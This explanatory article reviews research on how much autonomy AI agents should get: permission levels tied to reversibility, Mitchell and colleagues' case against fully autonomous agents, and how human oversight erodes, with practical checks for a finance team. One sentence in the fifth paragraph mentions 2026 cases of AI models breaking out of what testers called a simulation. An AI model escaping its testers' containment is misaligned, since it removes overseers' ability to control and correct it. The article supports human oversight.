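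The data system has more freedom mainly because people can check its results and reverse its actions. Better ability alone wouldn't justify giving the advisory system the same freedom. Zheng and colleagues expect to raise permission as they develop reliable automatic checks and ways to undo mistakes. They can also lower it again without reassessing what the system can do. They don't report how many errors the restrictions have prevented, so it is hard to tell whether one level below is the right setting. Under their approach, vendors who want more freedom for an agent may gain more from making its actions easy to undo than from raising its benchmark score.

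In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue against building such agents, however capable they are. They reviewed products and research and sorted the benefits and risks by 14 values, such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. For example, an agent that gets an answer wrong may base its next ten actions on it, while a chatbot makes only the one error. They see no clear benefit of full autonomy that outweighs these risks, so they recommend agents that people keep some control over.

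The paper defines "fully autonomous" narrowly, as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people have set. It ranks agents as less autonomous if they decide which steps to take and when to stop but can use only the functions that developers have given them. An invoice agent that pays small bills without approval belongs to this lower group. A manager therefore can't use the paper as an argument for approving every payment herself, although its title may suggest otherwise.

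The argument for human control is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and that people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping a person in charge of a nuclear launch, but its implications are less clear for software that writes its own code to convert an unusual file. The people in 1980 also had a second source of information, which many reviewers of AI work lack.

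Mitchell and colleagues' claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but it rests on sorting examples rather than measuring harm, and it doesn't show when the risk becomes too great. They also accept that efficiency and usefulness can rise with autonomy. The case for full autonomy therefore depends largely on whether it offers anything that a limited agent can't. Some researchers think it would teach us about human intelligence, and others hope that a fully autonomous general AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. Few finance directors would disagree, and the 2026 cases in which AI models broke out of what their testers had called a simulation are a good reason to take the limits seriously.

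A harder problem for their recommendation is that people may be unable to exercise the control they keep. Two of the same researchers co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that overseeing AI wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. A firm might then have a person in charge who can no longer tell a good payment from a bad one. The paper still supports human oversight. It recommends that developers build in pauses at important decisions and help supervisors regain an overview after an interruption. It also recommends that employers rotate the people who do the checking, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep their professional skills in use.

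Their case draws on many studies of automation and AI use, but they don't test whether these measures work with AI agents. Some are quick enough to try anyway. The finance manager could have each of her clerks process five randomly chosen invoices by hand each week before seeing what the agent did with them. At five minutes an invoice, this takes each clerk 25 minutes a week. It keeps the clerks in practice and gives her an independent check on the agent.
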